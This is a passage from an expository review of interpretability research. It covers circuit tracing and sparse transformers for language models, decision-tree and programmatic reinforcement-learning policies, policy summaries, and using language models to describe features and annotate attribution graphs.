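The same problem is harder for large robot policies built on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. A policy that controlled an arm with seven tokens per movement, at five movements a second, would produce 2,100 tokens a minute. Any one token might turn the wrist by a few degrees, so explaining it would tell us little about why the robot picked up one cup instead of another. We would need to explain a whole sequence of movements, and some of the features involved would respond to camera images, which are harder to summarise in a label than words are. The circuit studies discussed here all used models of text or code, so they don't show how well the methods would work on a robot.

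### Finding circuits more cheaply

Circuit tracing requires a lot of compute up front, because each model needs its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one would take about 210 GPU-hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 for a model with 9 billion, which is 18 times as many GPU-hours for roughly four times the parameters. However, the larger model's transcoder also has 2.5 times as many features and trains on three times as much text, so the figures don't isolate the effect of model size.

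Anthropic released software for drawing attribution graphs of models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), but training the transcoders is still an obstacle. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues found it too expensive to train a transcoder for a 7-billion-parameter model, so they used the much smaller GPT-2 for that part of their work.

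Other methods look for the parts of a model that handle a whole task, such as recalling facts, rather than the parts that produce one token on one prompt. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tried this kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that the standard techniques still worked at that size, but that the researchers only partly understood what the components they found did.

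Researchers usually find a circuit by changing one component at a time and seeing how the output changes, or by estimating the effects of many such changes at once. This takes a lot of computation when the components are features, because there are so many of them. The resulting circuits can also be enormous. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, report that an earlier method by Marks and colleagues could explain behaviour only with circuits of thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

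Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a method called CircuitLasso that needs less computation. They run the model on many examples and record how active each component is. They then predict the activity of each later component as a weighted sum of the activities of earlier ones, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The remaining nonzero weights are the edges of the circuit.

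CircuitLasso was about three times as fast as the strongest existing method and nearly as accurate on 17 tasks from a benchmark of small networks whose true circuits are known. It took an average of 16.3 seconds per task, compared with 49.1 seconds, and got an average of 3.16 edges wrong, compared with 2.98. Most of its errors were missing edges.

The saving was larger on Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, where CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and the alternative took 908. But in that experiment it only ranked the features in one layer, to find those that used gender to predict a person's profession. It selected 59, and someone still had to read them and decide which were about gender. The researchers traced a full circuit with labelled features only in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards.

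That circuit also shows a weakness of relying on recorded activity. One edge connects a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation, which probably arose because the two often appear in the same sentences. A method that changes the first feature and measures the effect on the second would be better at ruling out such edges. CircuitLasso reduces computation, but it doesn't make the circuit easier to read, and a reader may spend time on spurious edges.

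### Training models to have smaller circuits

We could instead train the model so that its circuits are small. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero throughout training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set level. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

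The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to choose the matching closing mark. The circuit is about the size of the animal trees that people could use, although understanding its nodes takes more background knowledge than answering a question about feathers.

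Another circuit led to a correct prediction about when the model would fail. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit showed that it averages a signal from the open brackets over the whole text instead of counting them. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label, because the researchers used the explanation to find a mistake they hadn't seen.

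However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, sparser weights shrink the circuits but worsen the model's predictions of code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the best ordinary ones.

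Reading the circuits was also slow. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple, and examining each by hand took about a day. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if the method works well. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role on their own, unlike weights in ordinary models. This is encouraging, but a model with ten million nonzero weights would have up to ten million separate explanations, and a reader would still need to know how they fit together.

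Draye and colleagues found a compromise that takes less compute. They start with a trained model and make only its attention sparse. They add a gate to each possible connection between two tokens, then continue training with a penalty on the number of open gates. The penalty automatically weakens if the model's predictions become worse than a set limit.

GPT-2 ended up using 0.22 percent of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44 percent. The loss in capability was small. OLMo's prediction error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, so it gave the correct next token about 4 percent less probability on average. The circuits for several standard tasks needed 5 to 97 times fewer connections. When GPT-2 had to repeat a string of letters, 9 attention heads accounted for 90 percent of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original.

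Sparse attention also helps with the gap in attribution graphs. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the researchers looked for the attention heads that carried information from "large" to the answer, "small". Five heads accounted for most of the effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Computing time for this kind of analysis fell from several hours to several minutes per graph.

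The method leaves the neuron layers dense, so it simplifies only part of the computation. The researchers also trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512, which are much shorter than an agent's run. The simpler circuits are in the retrained model, so if a company keeps using the original, the sparse version is a surrogate, with the same risk of behaving differently in unusual situations. If the company uses the sparse version instead, the explanation applies to the model people are using, but its predictions are slightly worse.

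### Does a larger model have to be harder to explain?

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models scale. Venkatesh tested a narrower version of this idea and found that a model's attention design was a better predictor than its parameter count of how concentrated its circuits were.

The study compares three models from each of two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. An attention head uses "keys" to find relevant tokens and "values" to carry information from them. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. In Qwen2.5, each group of six or seven heads shares one set, a design that saves memory and is common in recent models.

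Venkatesh gave the models three simple tasks. In the first, they had to finish a sentence about two people with the right name. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over a mango, for example, the missing recipient is Mary. In the second, they had to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and in the third, they had to recall facts with one-token answers. He then disabled attention heads, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80 percent. The table shows how many heads this took, using facts that all the models in a family knew:

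| Model | Parameters | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 5 | couldn't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the model families is much larger than any consistent effect of size. Within Pythia, the trend depends on how we measure it. More heads had to be disabled for facts in the largest model than in the middle one, but the largest has 1,024 heads and the middle one has 384, so the share fell from 13 percent to 9 percent. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the number of heads fell steadily with size, from 135 to 36 to 4. These results don't fit easily with a simple rule that circuits spread out as models grow.

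They are weaker evidence that the attention design is the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, training methods and how they split text into tokens. He also worded the factual questions differently for each family. Isolating the effect of the design would require training matching models that differ only in whether their heads share keys and values.

The counts may not be comparable either. Disabling one set of shared values in Qwen2.5 affects every head in the group, so a count of one head can mean that six or seven were affected. A part can also be necessary for a task without performing it. Cutting a computer's power cable stops it from adding, but the cable doesn't explain how it adds. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the crucial head was in the first layer for both names and facts. That layer may supply something that many tasks need, in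 which case finding the head would reveal little about how the model retrieves a fact such as the capital of France.

The largest models in the study have about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks require only one token of output, so the results may not apply to a much larger model working as an agent. We also can't infer from the number of heads how long an explanation of them would be. In the Chinchilla study, researchers could locate the relevant parts of a model ten times as large but had more trouble working out what those parts meant.

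## Which methods shorten explanations, and at what cost?

Training a language model to have small circuits takes far more computing power than ordinary training. Shortening the explanation of a smaller policy takes less, but it usually has other drawbacks. Researchers can cut branches from a tree, use more complicated tests in it, replace the network with a small policy, or show the reader only part of the behaviour. The result may perform worse, rely on features that need their own explanation, or no longer describe the original network.

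### Removing branches

A distilled tree often contains questions whose answers both lead to the same action, and removing them doesn't change the tree's behaviour. Ringer and Tokic's pruning method removes these questions, but it also cuts branches that do affect behaviour.

The method first runs the tree on the task, counts how often the agent reaches each node, and cuts a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree. If the return has fallen too far, it splits the batch in half and tries cutting each half separately, which lets it keep the few nodes that matter. After a successful cut, it counts the visits again.

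The table shows some of the steps for LunarLanderContinuous, a version of LunarLander in which the agent can vary the power of the engines. The original network scored 262.

| Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
| 33 | 194.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 31 | 168.2 |

The 32-leaf tree earned 87 percent as much return as a tree 32 times its size. But the returns are noisy (206.4 ± 91.0 for the 32-leaf tree), and removing one more leaf lowered the average by 38 points. The 32-leaf tree's score may be due to lucky test episodes, so anyone who picked the tree for that score should test it again on new ones.

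Pruning also can't restore performance lost in distillation. The half-cheetah tree's return was little more than half its network's before Ringer and Tokic pruned it. On Walker2d, another simulated walking robot, the unpruned tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917.

The method is most likely to remove behaviour for rare situations. Suppose a delivery robot's tree has a branch that stops the robot when a fire alarm sounds. If no alarm sounds in the test runs, the agent never visits that branch, and cutting it does not lower the measured return. The method also checks only return, so fidelity may fall unnoticed.

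Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) report a larger reduction in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*. On a problem with 1.5 million states, they made an existing tree 90 percent smaller and gave up only 1 percent of the best possible performance. Their method needs an exact model of the task, including the probability of every outcome, and researchers often don't have such a model for the tasks on which they train networks.

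### Changing the questions

A tree can also become smaller if each question combines variables, as when a single test of the difference between two queues replaced dozens of tests at the crossroads. Such questions are called oblique. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called INTERPRETER, which gives the tree-fitting algorithm the state variables and the difference between every pair of them. The method then rewrites the finished tree as a short Python program.

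On Atari games, trees that tested one variable at a time scored far below the networks, even with many nodes. With oblique tests, which combine several variables, programs of 64 nodes matched or beat the network on six of eight games. The method failed to match the networks on Tennis and two walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of variables. The version of Seaquest in this study has 172 variables, which form 14,706 pairs, and the computer ran out of memory. The researchers then dropped the variables that never change, leaving 54 variables and 1,431 pairs.

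Oblique questions can also be hard to interpret. In one test, INTERPRETER produced a program that perfectly copied a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives doses of 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. But one of the program's five questions subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen, and another subtracts the weight of the plants. An agronomist confirmed that the program used sensible variables, but most readers would still find the expert's one-sentence rule much clearer.

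Like VIPER's Pong tree, the Atari programs rely on other software to find the objects on the screen. In these experiments, that software read the objects' coordinates from the game's memory. A robot with a camera would need something like a neural network to find objects, and the program couldn't explain that network's mistakes. The list of objects may also leave out something important. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn to watch its oxygen in Seaquest if the list doesn't include the oxygen bar, and that software may omit the walls in Ms. Pac-Man because it treats them as background.

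Concept bottlenecks have the same weakness. These are policies that can act only on named concepts, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. One such system, SCoBots, produces readable rules for Atari games, but it needs language models and human experts to help define which rules are possible.

Some of the complexity has therefore moved from the tree into its features. This is a good trade if the reader understands the features and can trust the software that measures them. In Pong, for example, one of the six conditions in a small program used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights are almost perfectly correlated in the normal game, so the program played well, but policies that rely on the opponent can fail in a version where it stands still after returning the ball. The researchers replaced one variable name with the other, and the program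 then worked in both versions without retraining. They found this easy because the variable had a name. If the feature had been an unlabelled output of an image network, they would have had to explain that network first.

### Training a small policy from the start

Researchers can train a small tree to do the task itself, instead of copying a network and shrinking the copy. The tree is then both the policy and its explanation, so the explanation has perfect fidelity.

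*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a tree that has a single leaf, so the agent takes the same action everywhere. The algorithm adds a question only if the estimated increase in return exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly while the tree stays the same and goes back up after each new question. On a simple navigation task, the resulting trees averaged 20.2 nodes and a reward of −18.59. An earlier method, which added questions to predict rewards more accurately, averaged 194.2 nodes and −75.73. When the researchers limited the earlier method to trees of about 20 nodes, its reward fell to about −103.

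Other settings gave trees of only seven nodes. Nine of ten runs did about as well as the larger trees, but one failed to learn a good policy. The paper gives detailed results for only this task.

#### Finding the best tree of a given size

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, can prove that no tree within a size limit performs better. Their method, OMDT, writes the whole problem as a set of equations and inequalities for a standard optimisation program. It maximises

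$$\sum_{s}\sum_{a} x_{s,a}\, r_{s,a},$$

where x is how often the agent takes action a in state s, counting later visits for less, and r is the average reward for doing so. The equations make these frequencies agree with the rules of the task. Other variables, each either 0 or 1, specify the question at each node and the action at each leaf. If the leaf for a state holds one action, the frequency of every other action in that state must be zero. The solver can rule out large groups of trees without trying them individually, which is essential because some of these problems have more than 10^20 possible trees.

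Trees with seven questions came close to the best possible return on 8 of 13 small problems. On a three-dimensional navigation task, a seven-question tree performed as well as a 68-question tree that copied the optimal policy exactly.

The table compares OMDT with VIPER, using at most seven questions for both. A score of 0 means playing at random, and 1 is the best possible score for a policy of any size:

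| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Copying a good policy can be a poor way to get a small one. In Frozen Lake, for example, an agent crosses slippery ice and has to avoid holes. The optimal policy often goes through the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER uses some of its tree's few leaves to copy what happens there. But the tree is too small to copy the whole route, and an agent following it never reaches that side, so those leaves are useless. Too few remain to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT doesn't copy a route, so it can use all its leaves where the agent goes.

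OMDT needs the probability and reward of every possible move, whereas VIPER only needs a simulator. OMDT also becomes slow as the number of states grows, which is why it lost at tic-tac-toe. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) break the problem into a series of smaller ones. They estimate how valuable each state is, find the best tree for those estimates, and repeat. They report finding good trees about ten times as fast as existing methods, but SPOT still needs a finite list of states. Cart-pole doesn't have one unless we divide its continuous variables into ranges.

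#### Training a tree like a network

Networks learn through many small adjustments, each in a direction that improves the result. This doesn't work directly on a tree because a slight change to a cutoff usually changes no decisions. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) address this with a method called SYMPOL. The agent always acts on the tree's yes-or-no answers, but the training algorithm treats those answers as gradual when calculating how to adjust the tree.

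SYMPOL's trees had an average of 50.5 nodes after the removal of redundant branches. Trees distilled from networks with a depth limit of 8 averaged 291.6. These are their average returns on four tasks:

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Lava crossing | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

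Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL has no information loss, meaning that people can read the trained policy without first converting it into something else. The policy can still perform much worse than a neural network, as it does on LunarLander. The limit on tree size may not be the main reason, since there may be a good small tree that SYMPOL failed to find. Ringer and Tokic pruned a tree to 32 leaves (63 nodes), and it scored 206.4 on the continuous version of the same task, although the two versions aren't directly comparable.

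SYMPOL did better on tasks where the agent moves between squares and has to recognise objects. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), trees suit such tasks because each question can check one category, such as whether lava is ahead. Physical movement more often depends on combinations of variables.

The small trees helped explain the policies they represented. On mountain car, SYMPOL's tree mainly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. The same one-question rule was present, but hard to see, in the 165 questions distilled by Dahlin and colleagues. In another task, the agent reliably reached a goal while avoiding lava, but none of its tree's questions were about the goal, because it had learned to follow the wall. Marton and colleagues predicted that the agent would fail if the goal moved, and it did. They then trained it with the goal and lava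 in random places, and the new tree included questions about the goal.

However, a SYMPOL tree explains only itself, so a company that already uses a network would have to replace the network to benefit.

#### Writing the policy as a program

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for a policy in the form of a short program. They first train a network, but only to guide the search towards programs that act like it. A person supplies a sketch, a template that limits the kinds of program the search can try. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed programs that switch between simple controllers of a kind engineers have long used.

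The program for acceleration uses only 2 of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for one engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and a slightly lower one otherwise.

This program, together with one for steering, took 61.56 seconds per lap on an easy track, compared with 54.27 for the network. On a harder track, the programs took 2 minutes 38.87 seconds, which was 45 percent slower than the network. But they steered more smoothly and finished all four tracks not used in training, while the network crashed on every one.

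Without the sketch, the search found no program in twelve hours that could complete a lap. The sketch includes an engineer's knowledge of how to control a car, so a similar method would be harder to use on a task that nobody knows how to do.

### Does a readable policy have to perform worse?

Vos and Verwer note that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has disputed the common assumption that a readable model must perform worse than a complicated one. The best tree with seven questions can't earn more on a task than the best policy of any size, because the tree is itself one of those policies. But it can earn just as much, and it nearly did on 8 of Vos and Verwer's 13 problems. It can also beat a trained network, because training rarely finds the best possible policy.

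There is even a proof for one family of tasks. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) consider mazes with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions. They prove that an optimal policy always exists in the form of a tree with oblique questions and a depth of order

$$\log k + 2^{d}.$$

In two dimensions, the method extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze. These lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either completely free or completely blocked. The agent can always follow a shortest route that goes from one crossing of these lines to the next. The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines. It then compares the rectangle's four corners and sends the agent to the one on the shortest route.

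With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction, including those through the goal. Finding the rectangle takes about 16 questions and choosing a corner takes three more, so a person could follow any single decision. But the lines cross at up to 40,401 points, and the tree has a separate leaf for each, so nobody would read all of it.

Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth, so their theorem shows that being able to follow one decision doesn't require giving up any performance in these mazes. It doesn't show that the whole policy is readable, although a different construction might give a smaller tree. The bound also becomes useless in high dimensions. If d is 17, the number of state variables in half-cheetah, then 2^d is 131,072.

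The proof shows that a policy can be interpretable without performing worse, at least by this measure. We know much less about harder tasks, because a method's failure to find a good small policy doesn't prove that none exists. Mansour and colleagues make the same point about Go and chess, where nobody has found a readable policy that matches the strong networks.

### Dividing the policy

Several small trees may be easier to read than one large one. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) train a set of small trees, called experts, and a gate that selects which expert to use in each state. The gate compares weighted sums of the state variables, so it can divide the states along a slanted line, while each split in an expert tests only one variable.

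In one example, the best action in a square grid changes at the diagonal. VIPER needed 9 nodes for a 5-by-5 grid and 21 for a 10-by-10 grid. The divided policy needed three nodes for either grid, one for the gate's test and one for each of the two experts' actions. On LunarLander, the best divided policy scored over 260, while VIPER's best tree scored about 215.

The gate can be harder to understand than the experts. For cart-pole, the method produced this complete policy, which pushes right if

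$$2.18\,x + 7.22\,v + 20.64\,\theta + 25.33\,\omega > -1$$

and left otherwise. Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. It chose the same action as the network more than 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for VIPER's best tree.

Anyone with a calculator can apply this rule, but its logic isn't obvious. The weight on the cart's position is positive, so being too far right counts in favor of pushing the cart further right. This works because the push tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to move left to stay under it. A reader who doesn't know this might reasonably think the sign is a mistake. With 17 variables, there would be far more of these effects to work out.

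A person can also choose where to divide the policy. INTERPRETER's programs did poorly on Tennis, so Kohler and colleagues trained one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a test to choose between them. The pair did better than a single 64-node program.

Hierarchical policies divide behaviour into subtasks. A delivery robot might have one policy that chooses where to go next and another that steers it there. We could explain the first policy in a sentence, such as "collect the parcel, then take it to the right office", and explain steering once for all the offices. Mansour and colleagues mention a system by Shu and colleagues in which a person supplies the subtasks.

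Dividing a policy into subtasks shortens the explanation most when the policy uses the same subtask many times. If each subtask occurs only once, the total explanation may be as long as before. Someone who checks each subtask separately could also miss problems that arise between them. For example, a delivery robot might collect parcels correctly and steer correctly but choose an office it can't reach before its battery runs out.

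### Showing only part of the policy

We can leave the policy unchanged and show readers a few examples of what it does. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced a widely used method of this kind, HIGHLIGHTS, in 2018. It picks short clips around the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It measures a state's importance as the difference between the expected returns of the best and worst actions (*From Actions to Words*, 2025), which is almost the same quantity that VIPER uses to choose its training examples.

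Suppose a delivery robot is next to some stairs. If its expected return is 90 for turning away and 10 for driving forward, the importance is 80. In an empty corridor, the returns might be 90 and 88, so the importance would be 2. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore show the stairs rather than the corridor. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, so the reader doesn't see several nearly identical clips of the stairs.

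A policy summary made of clips can be as short as we want. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes the number of clips as a fixed limit, needed because people can't review every state. But a short summary covers very little. Five clips of 20 steps, chosen from 50 full-length cart-pole episodes, would show 100 of 25,000 steps, or 0.4 percent.

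Readers have to guess what the agent does in the situations left out, and they can easily guess wrong. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* warns that people may assume the agent behaves the same way elsewhere and so misjudge its overall performance. For example, someone who sees the robot avoid the stairs five times may conclude that it performs well, even though it gets lost in most corridors.

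The same problem affects comparisons between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that different agents are likely to have the same important states. If two robots both avoid the stairs, their summaries may look alike even if only one robot can deliver parcels. The paper proposes summarising the agents' disagreements instead, which is better for choosing between two robots but won't reveal a mistake they both make.

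HIGHLIGHTS can also miss a danger that the agent hasn't learned about, because the importance score uses the agent's own estimates of return. If the robot has wrongly learned that driving down the stairs is nearly harmless, it may estimate 90 for turning away and 89 for driving forward. The stairs then have an importance of 1, and the summary will probably leave them out.

A well-chosen set of examples may still mislead someone who generalises from them in an unexpected way. Suppose the clips show a robot going around two wet patches. One reader may conclude that it avoids anything that looks like a wet patch. Another may conclude that it is protecting its wheels and will also avoid gravel. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) simulated both kinds of reasoning in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. Simulated readers reconstructed the policy less accurately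 from summaries designed for the other kind of reasoning. In an experiment, the kind of reasoning people used depended on the context, so no single way of choosing examples is likely to suit everyone.

*Interestingness Elements* suggests adding figures for the agent's overall performance and a short description of what the clips are meant to show. The robot's summary could include its 40 percent delivery completion rate and a note that the clips show only its most important decisions. This would correct the false impression that the robot is reliable, but readers still wouldn't know why the other 60 percent of deliveries fail.

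Answering one question at a time also keeps explanations short and lets readers choose what they learn about. The answer to "When do you return to base?" may need only two clauses, even if explaining the whole policy would fill a book. But readers have to know what to ask. If the robot often waits in front of the fire exit, a manager who asks only about deliveries and batteries won't find out.

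## Can AI systems read explanations that are too large for people?

A language model could read the robot's whole policy and report anything odd, so a manager might learn about the fire exit without thinking to ask about it. Under this proposal, the explanation can be as large as it needs to be, because a person reads only the model's report. Researchers have taken the idea furthest with language models themselves, using one model to describe the parts of another.

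### Describing features automatically

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave GPT-4 the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, and it wrote a short description of what those texts had in common. A second copy of GPT-4 then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some text. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, with 1 for a perfect match.

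Suppose a neuron's activity on the words "driving from Texas to Dallas" is 0, 0, 10, 0 and 4. The description "the word Texas" might lead to the prediction 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, which scores 0.92. "Texas and its cities" might lead to 0, 0, 10, 0, 10, which scores 0.88. Both descriptions score high, even though the first predicts too little activity on "Dallas" and the second too much.

Few descriptions of real neurons scored so well. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons weren't very interesting. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

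Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in a set of course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores rose slowly when a larger model wrote the descriptions but "plummet" as the explained model grows. That is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to delegate the reading of large models to AI systems. The drop may be partly due to describing neurons, which are harder to label than features. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to describe, and these scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. But they had adjusted the combinations to score well.

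Later work mostly describes features, which researchers extract with a sparse autoencoder, a network much like a transcoder. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes features from two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The features scored much higher than neurons. The study didn't compare a wide range of model sizes, so we don't know whether scores for features also fall as the explained model grows.

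They replaced the prediction of exact activity with two simpler tasks. In detection, a model predicts from the description whether a piece of text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given text with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. People's ratings of 81 descriptions had a correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores.

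Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features costs about $200, while scoring the descriptions by detection costs about $5,900. If the model writing a description is given only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, the description tends to be too narrow, but texts from the whole range of activation can make it too broad. Some features are easier to understand by their effects. One makes the model being explained write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern.

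*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains features without collecting example texts. It inserts a feature into a language model and trains the model to describe the feature's meaning, which saves computation once training is done.

### Annotating attribution graphs

An attribution graph with labelled features still has hundreds of nodes, which a researcher has to group by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use GPT-5 mini to do this instead. The model describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. Annotating a graph with about 80 nodes costs 3 to 6 cents, and annotating one with about 585 nodes costs 61 cents.

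Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. They didn't measure how often the two sets of groups matched. Instead, they tested whether a language model could use a group's description to pick out its members:

| Groups made by | Finds the one member among 10 features | Finds the 5 matching texts among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
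| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The wrong answers in this test came from features left ungrouped. The test may therefore be easier for a method that groups nearly everything relevant, so the 93.4 percent doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 mini groups features better than people do.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by what they do instead of by their descriptions. It calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons with similar profiles across many prompts, and language models describe the groups. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

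An expert and a language model each described eight groups in the circuit that answers the question about Dallas, and another model scored the descriptions. On what activates a group, the expert averaged 0.78 and the language model 0.77. On what a group does to the output, the expert averaged 0.65 and the language model 0.81. However, each of the language model's descriptions was the best-scoring of 20 attempts, which favours the model if the expert made only one attempt at each.

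Tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model being explained, gave better evidence for some of the automatic labels. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 percent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent.

### Scoring how readable a policy is

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses language models to judge whether a policy written as a program is readable. One copy of GPT-4 explains the program in plain language, and another rebuilds it from that explanation. The score measures how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original, taking the best of five attempts. A third copy rejects explanations that use programming jargon. Without that check, the first copy could describe the code line by line, and even a neural network would be judged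 readable if the explanation listed its weights.

Ordinary programs for ten standard programming problems all scored 1, while every winning entry from a contest for unreadable code scored 0. In a test of 20 policies for MicroRTS, a small strategy game, policies rebuilt from the explanations chose the same action as the originals 94.5 percent of the time. Adding 10 lines of useless code to each original lowered this to 86.6 percent, and adding 23 lines lowered it to 73.2 percent. A randomly chosen policy from the same set matched the original 73.3 percent of the time, so by this measure the explanations of the longest versions were almost no help.

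GPT-4 also did worse with longer programs, even when the extra lines changed nothing. A current model could probably ignore 23 useless lines, but its higher score wouldn't mean that people could. Bashir and colleagues warn that a model may have more knowledge of a game than the people who want to learn from the program. The study included no human readers, and the researchers still consider user studies the gold standard.

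### Why delegate the reading?

The argument for delegation is mostly about time and money. A person would need years to read one attribution graph for every token in a 5,000-token run. GPT-5 mini could annotate them all for about $3,050, at 61 cents each. Graphs for tokens late in a long run might be larger and cost more, but Patel and colleagues found that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of features. Doubling the size of an explanation would therefore roughly double a small bill, but it might make a human reader give up.

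Delegation also lets people find things they didn't know to ask about. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of a model completing sentences from Wikipedia, and another language model picked ten for a person to read. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, which suggests the model was already working towards the name of a river.

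OpenAI expects the method to improve as the models that do the reading improve. The advantage is smaller for decision trees, because an ordinary program can already answer precise questions about a tree exactly. A language model would be more useful for thinking of the questions.

### What the report leaves out

The model's report has to be short, so the model decides what to omit from a large explanation. Patel and colleagues' system instructs it to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt or the answer. This makes the graph tidier, but an unexpected influence on the answer is likely to look unconnected, so the model may drop it. Boggess and colleagues' filter for robot predicates carries the same risk.

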